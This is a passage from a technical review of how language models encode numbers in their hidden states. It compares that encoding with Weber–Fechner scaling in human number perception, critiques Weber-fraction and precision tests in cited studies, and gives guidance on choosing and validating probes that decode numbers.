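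In a further comparison, Fu and colleagues kept problem length the same by training models on six-digit addition with two tokenizers, one with three digits per token and one that gave most six-digit numbers a single token. Only the three-digit tokenizer led to the usual peaks and readable remainders. This supports tokenization as the cause, but the other tokenizer needs close to a million number tokens instead of a thousand, so the model sees each one far less often.

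Fu and colleagues also changed the number base. A model trained on six-digit addition in base 10 had perfectly readable remainders mod 2, 5 and 10. In base 15, the readable remainders were mod 3, 5 and 15. The periods in these models therefore come from the base the numbers are written in, not from a general tendency toward 2, 5 and 10.

In base 16, the peaks fell at arbitrary periods and no remainder was readable. Fu and colleagues explain this with the Chinese remainder theorem. A remainder mod 10 is equivalent to a pair of remainders, mod 2 and mod 5, which a model can calculate separately. Likewise, a remainder mod 15 splits into remainders mod 3 and mod 5. But 16 is 2⁴, which is not a product of two smaller numbers without a common factor, so a remainder mod 16 does not split into independent parts.

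This explanation seems incomplete. In base 16 as in base 10, whether a sum is even depends only on whether each of the two numbers is even, so a feature of period 2 should still be useful. The result would also be weaker evidence if the base-16 model had not learned to add. Models trained in other bases could test the explanation. If it is right, they should not develop readable remainders in base 8 or 9, which are powers of a single prime, but should develop remainders mod 3 and mod 4 in base 12.

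## Does the compression resemble Weber–Fechner scaling in humans and animals?

People can easily tell 10 dots from 20, but struggle to tell 110 from 120. How well they distinguish two quantities depends on the ratio between them, and one explanation is that the brain represents quantities on a logarithmic scale. AlQuabeh and colleagues present the compressed spacing in language models as a parallel to human perception, but they assumed that the human scale is logarithmic and tested only models. Psychologists still disagree about the human scale, because several kinds of spacing can produce the same errors.

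### From Weber's law to a logarithm

Weber's law dates from 1834. It states that the smallest noticeable increase in a stimulus, ΔS, is a fixed fraction of its size:

ΔS / S = k

The constant k is the Weber fraction. Someone with a Weber fraction of 0.2 can only just tell 12 from 10, or 120 from 100.

Fechner added the assumption that every just noticeable difference increases the sensation by the same amount. Each such step multiplies the stimulus by 1 + k, so after m steps from a starting value S₀ it is

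S = S₀·(1 + k)^m

Solving for m gives

m = ln(S/S₀) / ln(1 + k)

If every step feels equally large, the sensation is proportional to m and therefore grows with the logarithm of the stimulus. With k = 0.2, going from 10 to 100 takes about 12.6 steps, and so does going from 100 to 1,000.

Weber's law describes which differences people can detect. Fechner added an assumption about how large those differences feel, which Stevens rejected. Stevens had people assign numbers to their sensations and proposed a power law, in which sensation grows as S^β. Weber's law also leads to a power law if each just noticeable difference increases the sensation by the same percentage instead of the same amount. Cacioli cites exponents from Stevens including about 0.33 for brightness, which gives a compressed scale, and 3.5 for electric shock, which gives an expanded one, so a sense can obey Weber's law with either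 kind of scale.

### Two codes that produce the same errors

Dehaene (2007) describes the internal representation of a number n as a random position on a line. The position follows a normal distribution with mean q(n) and standard deviation w(n). An observer who compares m and n by their positions is then correct with probability

Φ( |q(m) − q(n)| / √(w(m)² + w(n)²) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Dehaene favours a logarithmic line with the same noise everywhere, so q(n) = ln n and w(n) = σ. Gallistel and Gelman have defended an evenly spaced line on which the noise grows in proportion to the number, so q(n) = n and w(n) = σ·n. Psychologists call this kind of noise scalar variability.

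On both lines, accuracy depends only on the ratio of the two numbers. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for σ = 0.2.

| Ratio | Logarithmic line, constant noise | Even line, proportional noise |
|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | 56.8% | 56.8% |
| 1.2 | 74.0% | 73.9% |
| 1.5 | 92.4% | 91.7% |
| 2 | 99.3% | 98.7% |
| 3 | over 99.9% | 99.9% |

No realistic accuracy experiment could distinguish between these columns. How well neighbouring numbers can be told apart depends only on the spacing between them divided by the noise, so stretching part of the number line has no effect if the noise there grows by the same factor.

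Linear and logarithmic codes differ in the shape of the noise. Suppose a neuron responds most strongly to 4 and half as strongly to 2.8. If its response is symmetrical on a linear scale, it will also respond half as strongly to 5.2, because 2.8 and 5.2 are equally far from 4. If its response is symmetrical on a logarithmic scale, that number will be 5.7, because 5.7/4 is about the same ratio as 4/2.8. Recordings from neurons can therefore help distinguish the two codes when accuracy can't, although the difference is small and displays contain only whole numbers of dots.

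### Evidence from people and monkeys

Moyer and Landauer (1967), in *Time required for Judgements of Numerical Inequality*, asked how educated adults decide which of two digits is larger. They measured reaction time because adults make almost no errors on this task. Responses were faster when the difference between the digits was larger, as they are when people compare physical quantities such as lengths. If people simply looked up the answer in memory, there would be no obvious reason for 5 and 6 to take longer than 2 and 9.

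This distance effect suggests that people convert digits into approximate magnitudes, but it doesn't show that those magnitudes are compressed, because distant numbers would also be easier to compare on an evenly spaced number line with constant noise. The size effect is more informative. People take longer to compare 8 with 9 than 1 with 2, even though both pairs differ by one. Either a compressed number line or noise that increases with size could cause this.

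The main neural evidence that Cacioli cites comes from Nieder and Miller's *Coding of Cognitive Magnitude* (2003). They recorded neurons in the prefrontal cortex of monkeys judging the number of dots in displays. Individual neurons responded most strongly to particular numbers, and a compressed scale described the responses better than a linear one. This supports Dehaene's version over a linear scale with proportional noise, at least for small sets of dots.

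In *Log or Linear?* (2008), Dehaene, Izard, Spelke and Pica tried to observe the scale more directly. They asked the Mundurucu, an Amazonian people with limited access to schooling and no words for exact numbers above three, to show where quantities belonged on a line. The midpoint of a line from 1 to 10 is 5.5 if the spacing is even and about 3.2 if it is logarithmic. The Mundurucu's placements of sets of dots leaned towards the logarithmic pattern. *More linear than log?* (2022) compares these placements to those of American preschoolers.

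According to *Money counts* (2025), Mundurucu with more years of education placed spoken Portuguese numerals linearly, but participants placed Mundurucu numerals logarithmically regardless of education. The same people could therefore produce both patterns, depending on how the researchers presented the numbers. This is hard to explain if placements simply reflect a single internal scale.

In a 2009 comment in *Science*, Cantlon, Cordes, Libertus and Brannon raised a related objection, arguing that an evenly spaced scale with scalar variability could account for the results. On such a scale, average placements should still be even unless something else affects how people respond. For instance, people might place two numbers further apart if they can distinguish them more easily, which would produce logarithmic placements even though the internal scale is evenly spaced.

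In *Response to comment on "Log or linear?"*, Dehaene, Izard and colleagues (2009) accepted that placements may not reflect the subjective scale, but considered the linear account's extra assumptions questionable. They also accepted that the task may draw on a general ability to relate space to other dimensions, but noted that the Mundurucu spontaneously chose number when other dimensions were available.

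Later work gives further reasons to be careful with number-line placements. *Money counts* reports that some researchers argue participants use proportional reasoning, for example by judging a number against the ends of the line. *More linear than log?* reports that Yupno adults in Papua New Guinea put quantities at one end of the line or the other. *Number Concepts without Number Lines in an Indigenous Group* concludes from research among the Yupno that people can have number concepts without mapping them onto a line.

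Western children also give more space to small numbers when they place numbers on a line from 0 to 100. According to *Fast or Slow?*, the pattern becomes mostly linear between kindergarten and fourth grade. Alternatively, young children may use two linear scales, one for units and one for tens. This is very similar to the piecewise linear code that would have passed Cacioli's test for logarithmic spacing, and to the break at 100 that Kantamneni and Tegmark found in GPT-J. Studies of children and of models both have difficulty distinguishing a smooth logarithmic scale from one that bends where the numerals get longer.

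### Spacing and resolution in models

Researchers measure how well people tell numbers apart and infer from this how the numbers are spaced in the mind. With language models, they usually measure the distances between hidden states, which are often roughly logarithmic for written numbers. They then have to work out what counts as noise, because a model computes practically the same hidden state each time it processes the same prompt and so has no direct equivalent of the trial-to-trial variation in a brain.

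One possible substitute is the variation in a number's hidden state from sentence to sentence, but Cacioli found in a follow-up that this variation falls as numbers grow, the opposite of scalar variability. If a model had logarithmic spacing and this variation limited its discrimination, its Weber fraction would shrink as numbers grew. At the rates he measured along the first principal component, the fraction would be about 2 to 7 times smaller at 1,000 than at 10, so the model would discriminate large numbers better, in relative terms, than small ones.

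Cacioli also fitted a Stevens exponent of about 0.01 to the models. He compares it with human exponents and concludes that models compress quantities more strongly than any human sense. But the two kinds of exponent measure different things, because he fitted his to distances between hidden states, while Stevens fitted the human ones to numbers that people assigned to sensations.

A person with a purely logarithmic scale could still produce one of Stevens's exponents. Suppose the internal response to a light is a·ln S and the internal response to a numeral N is b·ln N. If the person picks the numeral whose response matches that of the light, then

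b·ln N = a·ln S, so N = S^(a/b)

With a/b = 0.33, this gives the exponent for brightness, even though both internal scales are logarithmic. So the human exponents don't show that human sensory codes are less compressed than the models' codes.

Cacioli planned a separate test of resolution. He defined local precision as

1 / ‖h(n′) − h(n)‖

where n and n′ are neighbouring numbers in his list, and predicted that precision would fall as numbers grew. For plain numbers, it fell significantly at 31 of 33 layers in Llama. Mistral failed the test for numbers, and Qwen showed no significant fall at any of its 29 layers. For durations, precision fell in both Llama and Mistral, but the test failed for lengths. He reports the hypothesis as unsupported and calls the failures unexplained.

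The failures may come from the test itself. This formula gives high precision when neighbouring hidden states are close together, which is when they should be hardest to tell apart. With a logarithmic code for consecutive integers, precision would therefore rise with number size. His list of 26 numbers is also unevenly spaced, with steps of 1 at the start and up to 300 at the end. On this list, a purely logarithmic code would give a rank correlation of only −0.09 between size and precision, while an evenly spaced code would give −0.96.

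So the test, as the paper defines it, favours the wrong code. Mistral and Qwen could have failed it because their spacing is close to logarithmic, while Llama's success would suggest that its steps between neighbours grow more than they would on a logarithmic scale. But Cacioli also divided the distances by the differences in log n, and the result was nearly constant in all models, which fits logarithmic spacing. He acknowledges that this version is exploratory. It repeats his earlier finding about distances and does not measure how well the models can tell numbers apart.

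### Llama's Weber fraction

Cacioli measured discrimination by asking models questions such as whether "three dozen" or "twenty-eight" is larger, to avoid pairs of plain numerals, which models can compare digit by digit. The 1,500 pairs covered five base sizes and six ratios from 1.05 to 3. Accuracy was 50% in his preregistered format because the model favoured one answer position, so he added the labels A and B and used each model's chat format.

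| Model | Correct | Weber fraction | 95% interval | Better predictor of accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 78.5% | 0.201 | 0.039 to 0.360 | Ratio |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 74.8% | 0.529 | Not given | Absolute difference |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 83.9% | 0.179 | 0.037 to 1.533 | Ratio |

He gives a human range of 0.10 to 0.25, which includes the estimates for Llama and Qwen, but the intervals around those estimates are too wide to show that the models match humans. Llama's interval extends from far better discrimination than humans have to clearly worse. At the upper end of Qwen's interval, one quantity would have to be about two and a half times the other for the model to tell them apart reliably.

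Llama's accuracy at different ratios is a more serious problem. It rose from 75.2% at a ratio of 1.05 to 89.2% at a ratio of 3. For an observer with a logarithmic line and a Weber fraction of 0.20, the expected accuracies are

- ratio 1.05: Φ(ln 1.05 / (√2 × 0.20)) = Φ(0.17) = 57%
- ratio 3: Φ(ln 3 / (√2 × 0.20)) = Φ(3.88), or over 99.9%

Some researchers instead define the Weber fraction as the relative difference at which people are right 75% of the time. With that definition, the expected accuracy is still 57% at a ratio of 1.05 and almost perfect at 3.

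The same formula gives the Weber fraction that would be needed to produce each of Llama's results.

| Ratio | Observer with fraction 0.20 | Llama | Fraction needed to match Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | 57% | 75.2% | 0.05 |
| 3 | over 99.9% | 89.2% | 0.63 |

No single Weber fraction fits both ends of the curve. Llama is much better than the standard observer when the quantities are nearly equal, and much worse when one is three times the other. The estimate of 0.20 lies between the values that would fit each end, and happens to fall in the human range.

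The Weber fraction also depends heavily on the accuracy chosen as the threshold. If Llama's accuracy rises linearly with the logarithm of the ratio, the curve is so flat that the Weber fraction is about 5% with a threshold of 75% accuracy, but about 50% with a threshold of 80%.

A more natural explanation is that Llama sometimes misreads the question or an expression but otherwise compares fairly precisely. If it guessed on about 22% of the pairs, its accuracy could not exceed 89%. To reach 75.2% at the ratio of 1.05, it would need a Weber fraction of about 0.04 on the remaining pairs, much smaller than in people. Two endpoints cannot confirm this explanation, but they fit it better than they fit a human-like observer.

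Rounding may also have helped Llama on the closest pairs. No whole number is exactly 5% larger than 10, so pairs with small base sizes would have had larger ratios than intended. But with a Weber fraction of 0.20, an accuracy of 75% would require a typical ratio of about 1.21, far above the intended 1.05.

Qwen was also often confidently wrong, which suggests that it was not making noisy comparisons. Its entropy, which measures how evenly a model divides its probability among the possible answers, averaged only 0.077. A well-calibrated model that is wrong on 16% of the questions should average at least 0.22. Cacioli concludes that ratio effects do not require approximate processing. The low entropy could also mean that Qwen misread some expressions and then confidently compared the wrong quantities.

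Ratio still predicted accuracy better than absolute difference did in Llama (p = 0.006) and Qwen (p = 0.001). But Weber's law also requires the Weber fraction to be the same for small and large quantities. Cacioli planned a statistical test of this constancy but did not run it, because his criteria also counted an overall Weber fraction within the human range as success. In Llama, sensitivity varied across the five base sizes by about 29% of its average, which he describes as partial constancy.

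Mistral's results are harder to interpret. In a control with plain numerals such as 47 and 83, it scored 50.0% and seemed to choose by position alone, while Llama and Qwen scored 99.9%. Cacioli concludes that Mistral cannot use its representation of size for comparison. But he also reports nearly perfect accuracy on plain numerals for both Llama and Mistral in his intervention experiment. Mistral also got 74.8% right on the main task and 86.3% when the quantities appeared in a short context, where it showed a ratio effect. Mistral's low control score seems more likely to come from a problem with the prompts than from a general inability to compare sizes.

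Llama and Mistral performed at chance when comparing durations and lengths, even though distances between their hidden states fitted a logarithmic scale well. The questions mixed units, such as "1 year" and "200 days", so the models had to convert as well as compare. Cacioli had planned to switch to a single unit if the hidden states depended strongly on the units, which they did, but he left that version for later work.

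The closest human comparison to the experiment would be people judging the same written expressions without a time limit, and they would probably make few errors. Moyer and Landauer's participants compared digits almost perfectly, so the evidence for approximate magnitudes came from their reaction times. For a model comparing easy numerals, the nearest equivalent to reaction time might be the gap between the scores it gives the two answers, which could shrink for close numbers even if the model always chooses correctly.

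### Years near the present

Language models also show a compressed scale for years, centred roughly on the present. In *The Other Mind*, a 2026 AAAI conference paper, Li, Yao and colleagues asked 12 models to rate the similarity of every pair of years from 1525 to 2524. The models included GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and open models of up to 72 billion parameters, so this evidence covers much larger models than Cacioli's.

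They compared the ratings with the difference in log n, the edit distance between the written numerals, and a distance measured from a reference year R. For two years i and j on the same side of R, the last of these is

| log|R − i| − log|R − j| |

With R = 2025, the distance between 2005 and 2015 is ln 2, or 0.69, because 2005 is twice as far from 2025 as 2015 is. The distance between 1525 and 1625 is only 0.22, so the recent decade is about three times as long on this scale as the remote century. For years on opposite sides of R, the distance is the sum of the two logarithms.

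In most models, the reference-year distance predicted the ratings best. When the prompt described the same values as numbers instead of years, the ordinary logarithmic distance predicted them best in most models. The label therefore changed the scale that a model applied to the same digits.

A logarithmic code for the numerals themselves would space the years almost evenly, because a straight line accounts for more than 99% of the variance of log n over this range. Such a code therefore cannot produce the compression around the present. The reference-year formula is undefined for 2025 itself, and it gives 2024 and 2026 a distance of zero because each is one year away and the logarithm of 1 is 0.

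Li and colleagues fixed the reference year R at 2025 because letting it vary generally gave results they could not interpret. They also looked for where on the scale neighbouring years were rated least similar, and report relatively clear reference years for five models, ranging from 2010 for Llama-3.1-70B to 2024 for GPT-4o. This supports finer resolution for recent years in some larger models, but the exact year where resolution is finest is uncertain.

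They also examined neurons that responded more strongly to a value labelled as a year than to the same value labelled as a number. In several models, the average activity of these neurons was lowest near the present and rose towards the past and the future. In the best-fitting layer of Qwen2.5-72B, the logarithm of the distance from 2025 explained 76% of the variation for past years. That layer was one of many, so the figure probably overstates how well the logarithm fits in general.

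Probes of the hidden states suggest that the year scale develops as a model processes the prompt. In the Qwen models, the probes recovered the ordinary logarithmic distance more easily in early layers and the reference-year distance more easily in later ones. By the final layers, the ordinary distance had become much harder to recover. In the larger Llama models, both distances remained about equally recoverable in the final layers.

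Li and colleagues interpret these results as human-like perception of time that follows the Weber–Fechner law. The similarity could also come from the text people write, which describes recent years in more detail than remote ones and contains little that would distinguish 2350 from 2450. Three separate embedding models, which convert text into vectors, also clustered the distant past and the distant future. The models rated pairs of future years as more similar than pairs of past years, an asymmetry that a law based only on distance from the present would not predict.

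### Counting characters

Written numerals may be a poor counterpart to the dots in animal experiments, because digits already specify the exact quantity. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied a quantity that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku has to estimate for itself, the number of characters since the last line break. The model needs this count to predict the next break in text with a fixed line width, but its input consists of tokens with no stated length.

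Gurnee and colleagues found ten features (directions that a separate network had learned to pick out from the model's activity) that each responded to a range of character counts. For example, one was active at roughly 35–55 characters and another at roughly 45–65. The ranges gradually widened as the count increased, and this held for sets of features of different sizes. They compare this to how animal brains represent number.

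The model's average hidden states for different counts lay along a twisting curve, and six dimensions captured 95% of their variance. Replacing the hidden state's count component with the average for another count changed whether the model predicted a line break. This result shows that the model uses the representation, so it is better evidence of a working magnitude code than distances alone.

Under Weber's law, the width of each range in a code of this kind should be proportional to the count at its centre, not just increase with it. A range centred on 120 should therefore be six times as wide as one centred on 20. Gurnee and colleagues describe the widening but don't fit it to such a rule. The two ranges above are both about 20 characters wide, whereas proportional widening would make the second about 24, a difference too small to judge from rounded figures.

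The widening could also plausibly come from errors that add up across tokens. Attention heads in the first layer estimate the count roughly by multiplying the number of tokens by their average length, about four characters, and then correcting for unusually long or short tokens. If each token adds a small independent error, the total error grows with the square root of the count, so it would be only about 2.4 times as large at 120 characters as at 20.

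Probes trained to identify the exact count also responded over wider ranges as the count grew. After the second layer, their typical error was about 5 characters, averaged over counts from 1 to 150. Reporting the error separately for short and long lines would show whether it grows in proportion to the count, as Weber's law predicts, or with the square root of the count.

T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* repeated the line-wrapping setup in open models and also found features whose activity rises and then falls around particular positions. Because the models are open, anyone could measure the widths of these peaks directly.

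## Which geometry should a decoder assume?

The best decoder depends on what the decoded number is for. A logarithmic target suits rough size, digits or remainders suit exact values, and a probe trained on the comparison suits a choice between two options. Within a narrow range, a linear probe for n is usually enough. The same hidden states can support all four readings, so a decoder doesn't have to assume the model uses only one arrangement.

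| Purpose | Target | Probe | Reported error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rough size over several powers of ten | log n | Ridge regression at the number's last token | Median of 2.3% with one question format, 19% in scientific papers |
| Exact value | Each digit, or a remainder | One classifier or circular probe per digit | 8–9% of numbers up to 2,000 have a wrong digit |
| Larger of two numbers | Which one is larger | Logistic regression at the end of the prompt | 1–7% of pairs wrong |
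| Position within a narrow range | n | Linear regression | About 1.6 for numbers from 0 to 99 |

Yuchi and colleagues measured the errors for rough size and for comparisons, and Levy and Geva measured the errors for digits. The last figure follows from Kantamneni and Tegmark's fit to GPT-J. All these figures are for numbers written in the prompt and for models with 8 billion parameters or fewer. Since anyone can read those numbers in the prompt, decoding them is mainly a way to test a decoder before using it on a quantity that the text doesn't state.

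### What squared error rewards

A regression on raw values over a wide range fits mainly the largest numbers. Suppose a dataset has equally many numbers of each length from two to ten digits, like the one Zhu and colleagues used, and a probe is off by 10% on every number. Each extra digit multiplies the average squared error by 100, so the ten-digit numbers account for 99% of the total squared error and the two-digit numbers for about one part in 10¹⁶.

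A regression with n as the target can lose a lot of accuracy on small numbers for a slight gain on the largest. A 1% error on 5 billion is 50 million, and a probe that made errors of this size everywhere could decode 47 as about 50 million or as a negative number. With log n as the target, a 10% error adds the same amount to the loss at 47 as at 5 billion.

Piskorz, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026), in *Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression*, argue that log scaling also makes a probe concentrate on the largest values. Squared error on raw values does have this effect, but it is unclear why a plain logarithm would. A better reason for them to avoid logarithms is that their data included negative numbers and values near zero. They instead use one network to classify the order of magnitude and another to predict the value divided by that power of ten,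 so 580 becomes an exponent of 2 and a scaled value of 5.8.

The error measure also determines what a probe returns when the hidden state leaves the number uncertain. In the table, ln n is normally distributed around ln 100 with standard deviation σ, and each entry is the reading that minimises the average error.

| Error the probe minimises | σ = 0.2 | σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error in n | 102 | 165 |
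| Absolute error in n | 100 | 100 |
| Squared error in log n | 100 | 100 |
| Squared relative error in n | 94 | 22 |

Squared relative error treats numbers of all sizes alike, but it biases the probe toward low readings, because a reading that is too low can be off by at most 100%, while one that is too high can be off by any percentage.

### Converting a logarithm back

A log probe returns the median of the numbers compatible with a hidden state, while the mean is higher. If a reading of 100 is equally likely to come from 50 or 200, the errors balance on a logarithmic scale, but the average of the two numbers is 125. For normal errors with standard deviation σ in natural logarithms, the mean is

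mean = exp(reading) · exp(σ²/2)

The converted reading therefore understates the mean by a factor of 1.02 when σ is 0.2 and 1.65 when σ is 1. Most probes discussed here predict log₂ n, so their σ has to be multiplied by 0.693 before it goes into this formula.

The correction is unnecessary for ranking numbers or finding a typical value. It matters for totals, averages and expected values, because the error doesn't cancel out over many readings. With normal errors, a median error of 2.3% corresponds to a σ of about 0.034 and a bias of 0.06%, while a median error of 19% corresponds to a σ of 0.26 and a bias of 3.4%.

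The second estimate is probably too low, since some of the errors on scientific papers seem to be very large. On those papers R² was 0.51. If the natural logarithms of the numbers had a standard deviation of 2, the errors would have a standard deviation of 1.4, and the formula would give a factor of about 2.7. A safer correction is to compute exp(true log − predicted log) for every held-out example and multiply new readings by the average. This does not assume that the errors are normally distributed.

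### Reading digits

A decoder for digits should be a classifier or a circular probe. If a model represents the last digit only as a position on a circle of period 10, linear regression predicts the digit badly, because 9 and 0 are neighbours on the circle but far apart as targets. The best-fitting regression would predict 1.9 for both 1 and 3, and 7.1 for both 6 and 8. A classifier could identify every digit correctly from the same two coordinates.

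*Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* tried four digit probes: a circular one, a linear regression rounded to the nearest integer, a ten-way logistic classifier and a small neural network. The linear regression did poorly, perhaps partly because of this mismatch between the circle and the target. In *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, Levy and Geva note that linear probes showed similar trends to circular ones but were less effective.

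Joining separately decoded digits can produce large errors. If the probes read 577 as 977, two of the three digits are right but the value is off by 69%. A log reading is a useful check on the leading digits, where mistakes change the value most.

### Combining a rough size with a remainder

Suppose a log probe gives an estimate of 580 with a median error of 2.3%. Yuchi and colleagues define this error as a ratio, so about half of the true numbers should lie between 567 (580/1.023) and 593 (580 × 1.023). If a second probe gives 77 as the remainder after division by 100, the nearest candidates are 477, 577 and 677, and only 577 is close to the log probe's estimate.

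For a rough reading g, a remainder r and a period T, the combined value is

n = r + T · round((g − r)/T)

Here (580 − 77)/100 is 5.03, which rounds to 5 and gives 577.

The method fails if the rough reading is nearer to the wrong candidate. Candidates are T apart, so the rough error must be less than T/2. If e is the relative error, this requires

e · n < T/2, or n < T/(2e)

With e = 0.023, the limit is about 217 for T = 10, 2,170 for T = 100 and 21,700 for T = 1,000.

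The median error is 2.3%, so half of the readings are less accurate, and at 2,170 the method would choose the wrong candidate about half the time. The table gives the share of correct choices if the errors are normally distributed on a logarithmic scale and the remainder is always right.

| True number | T = 100 | T = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 577 | 99% | over 99% |
| 1,000 | 86% | over 99% |
| 2,170 | 51% | over 99% |
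| 5,000 | 23% | over 99% |
| 10,000 | 12% | 86% |

With period 100, a decoder is right at least 95% of the time only for numbers below about 760, roughly a third of the limit based on the median. Occasional large misses would make it right even less often.

A longer period extends the range but makes the remainder harder to decode. In Llama-3-8B, Fu and colleagues got a κ of 98.5 for mod 100 and 92.1 for mod 1,000. If errors in the remainder and the rough size are independent, a period of 100 gives better overall accuracy for numbers up to about 800, and a period of 1,000 does above that. This comparison is only illustrative, because the rough-size error comes from Mistral-7B and the remainder scores come from Llama.

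A decoder can also weight every candidate by how well it fits the rough reading, and the weights show when the answer is unreliable. With an error of 2.3%, 577 is tens of thousands of times more likely than 677. With an error of 19%, 577 is still the best candidate, but it has only about a quarter of the probability, and 477 and 677 are almost as likely. The combined decoder would output 577 in both cases, without showing that the second answer is much less certain.

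### Comparing options and working in a narrow range

When two numbers are read separately and then compared, the errors in both readings affect the result. If the errors are independent and normal, the difference between two log readings has a standard deviation √2 times that of a single reading. With a median error of 2.3%, the larger number must be about 8% greater for the order to be right 95% of the time. With a median error of 19%, it must be about 83% greater. Yuchi and colleagues found that comparing separate readings was even less accurate than this.

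A probe trained on the comparison can do better, but only if it reads a hidden state in which the model has already combined the options. Kirin (2026), in *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States*, explains why subtracting the options' hidden states is not enough:

w·(h_a − h_b) = w·h_a − w·h_b

The right side shows that the apparent comparison on the left is the difference between two separate scores. It is better to read from the end of the prompt, where attention can bring both numbers together.

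The probe should be trained on each pair in both orders, or it may learn the model's bias toward one position. If the size of the difference matters, log(a/b) is a better target than a yes-or-no answer.

Over a narrow range, n and log n work almost equally well as targets, but n gives errors in the original units. Even an R² of 0.99 leaves errors with a standard deviation of about 2.9 for numbers spread evenly from 1,000 to 1,100, so the probe could distinguish 1,020 from 1,060 but not from 1,022. A range that crosses a change in digit count, such as 70 to 130, needs separate error estimates below and above 100, because hidden states jump there.

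### How to check a decoder

The following procedure covers the main ways in which a number probe can appear to work better than it does.

1. Test dense runs of integers as well as numbers spread over several powers of ten. A set such as 10, 20, 50, 100 and 200 shows whether the decoder follows size, but all its members share a last digit. Runs such as 80–120, 480–520 and 4,980–5,020 show whether it can separate neighbours.
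2. Leave out whole ranges and notations. With a random split, the training set will usually contain 436 and 438 when the test asks for 437. Leaving out 400–499 is harder, though if the data stop at 999 it also removes every example of 4 as a hundreds digit. An ordinary classifier must then fail, while a circular probe may be able to fill the gap. Number words and scientific notation test whether the decoder reads more than one way of writing a number.
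3. Run control tasks. Besides the random vectors and shuffled embeddings that Kadlčík and colleagues used, a log probe needs a random target with the same number of digits, which shows how much of the score comes from length.
4. Choose the layer and the strength of the penalty on one set of examples, and report the error on another. *Beyond Behavioural Trade-Offs* is a counterexample. *Beyond Behavioural Trade-Offs* (2026) probed a model for the sign and intensity of the pain or pleasure attached to options, but fitted and scored its probes on the same prompts. It makes no claim that they generalise.
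5. Score competing targets on one error measure. Convert the readings of the raw, logarithmic and digit probes to ordinary numbers, then report the median relative error and the median absolute error separately for each power of ten. An average over the whole range would again favour whichever sizes dominate it.
6. Intervene on the decoded direction. Raising the reading from 50 to 80 should change the model's behaviour to what it would be for 80, which is a stricter test than checking that its answer rises. Random directions of equal length provide a baseline.

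A decoder that passes the first five tests is good enough to estimate a quantity. The sixth matters if the user also wants to claim that the model relies on what the decoder reads.

A probe can fail to recover information that is present in a layer. Štefánik and colleagues therefore treat the accuracy of their best probe as a lower bound on how accurately a layer represents numbers, since a better probe might recover more. A flexible probe can also make a layer appear to represent more than it does, by calculating a quantity that the model never calculated.

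### Numbers the model is about to write

The choice of target and the checks also apply to quantities that are not in the prompt, but the error rates don't. Arithmetic is the most favourable case. Kantamneni and Tegmark found helix features for a + b before the model had written the sum, so a model can represent both the rough size and the remainders of an answer it hasn't yet written.

Piskorz and colleagues gave Llama-2-7B a series of numbers and trained probes on the final token's hidden states from the last eight layers to predict the number the model would write next. Llama-2 writes one digit per token, so the length of a number is clear from the output only once the model finishes writing it. Yet the probes identified the order of magnitude more than 90% of the time before the model had written anything.

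For series between −1 and 1, they also tried to recover the mean of 100 forecasts sampled from the model. The probe's root-mean-square error was about 0.08, compared with 0.19 for guessing the average of the series and 0.29 for guessing its last value. These are weak baselines for a neural network trained on tens of thousands of series. The hidden states contain information about the series itself, so the probe may have partly learned to forecast instead of reading the model's forecast. Training the same network directly on the input numbers would be a useful control.

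Their final reading averages over the three most likely orders of magnitude, so it can be far from every candidate. If the probe gives 500 a probability of 90% and 5,000 a probability of 10%, the reading is 950. That is appropriate as an expected value but misleading as the model's most likely answer.

Piskorz and colleagues also trained probes for seven quantiles of the forecasts instead of reducing the distribution to one number. For the 95% quantile, the training error penalises a reading that is too low 19 times as heavily as one that is too high by the same amount. The spread between the decoded quantiles correlated strongly with the spread of the sampled forecasts.

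### Facts the model has to recall

AlQuabeh and colleagues tested numbers that a model has to recall, namely the birth years of celebrities and the populations of cities and countries. They asked Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.2-1B for these facts, kept the correct answers, and applied PLS to the hidden state at the question mark. The table gives the rank correlation between positions on the PLS line and the true values.

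| Model | Birth year | Population |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.84 | 0.63 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.03 | 0.62 |

The birth-year result for the larger model is encouraging, but the others are too weak for a useful decoder. The choice of target may partly explain this. PLS used the raw populations, so the largest places had the most influence on the direction, and a few people from remote centuries could have had a similar influence on the birth-year direction. The paper also doesn't mention a held-out test set for these fits.

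The scaling rate index of 0.50 for birth years in Llama-3.1-8B does not establish compression, although AlQuabeh and colleagues interpret it that way. They divided the answers into four equally sized groups instead of using powers of ten, so an index of 10 no longer means equal spacing. Equal spacing would give an index of 1 if each group covered the same number of years. If each group instead contained the same number of people, and most of the celebrities were recent, the later groups would cover fewer years, and even an evenly spaced code could have an index below 1.

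In *Revealing economic facts*, Buckmann, Nguyen and Hill (2025) used a more suitable target and a stricter test. They trained ridge regressions to estimate statistics for 3,142 US counties and 1,986 listed US firms, including population, total assets and market value. The prompts stopped just before the answer, as in "The population in Orange County, California in 2019 was". They took logarithms of skewed variables that could not be negative and cube roots of skewed variables that could be. No state had counties in both the training and test data, so the probe could not rely on learning each state's average.

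The probe usually ranked counties and firms more accurately than the model's written answers did, especially for obscure statistics such as the share of mortgages seriously in arrears. On average, its rank correlation was 16 percentage points higher for the 8-billion- and 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 models. A few dozen labelled examples were often enough to train it.

For population, the model's written answers were at least as good as the probe's estimates. The model gave the exact figure for many large counties, while the probe's estimates were only approximate. It therefore makes sense to ask the model for well-known numbers and to use a probe where the written answers cluster on a few round or typical values.

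These results show that hidden states are useful for estimating a statistic, but not that the model represents the statistic as a number. A county's hidden state may indicate that the county is rural, wealthy or near a large city, and a regression can combine such facts into an estimate. For most variables in the data on firms, a prompt containing only the company's name worked as well as one that asked for the statistic. This suggests that much of the information was about the company in general and was not computed to answer the question.

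### Option values and preferences

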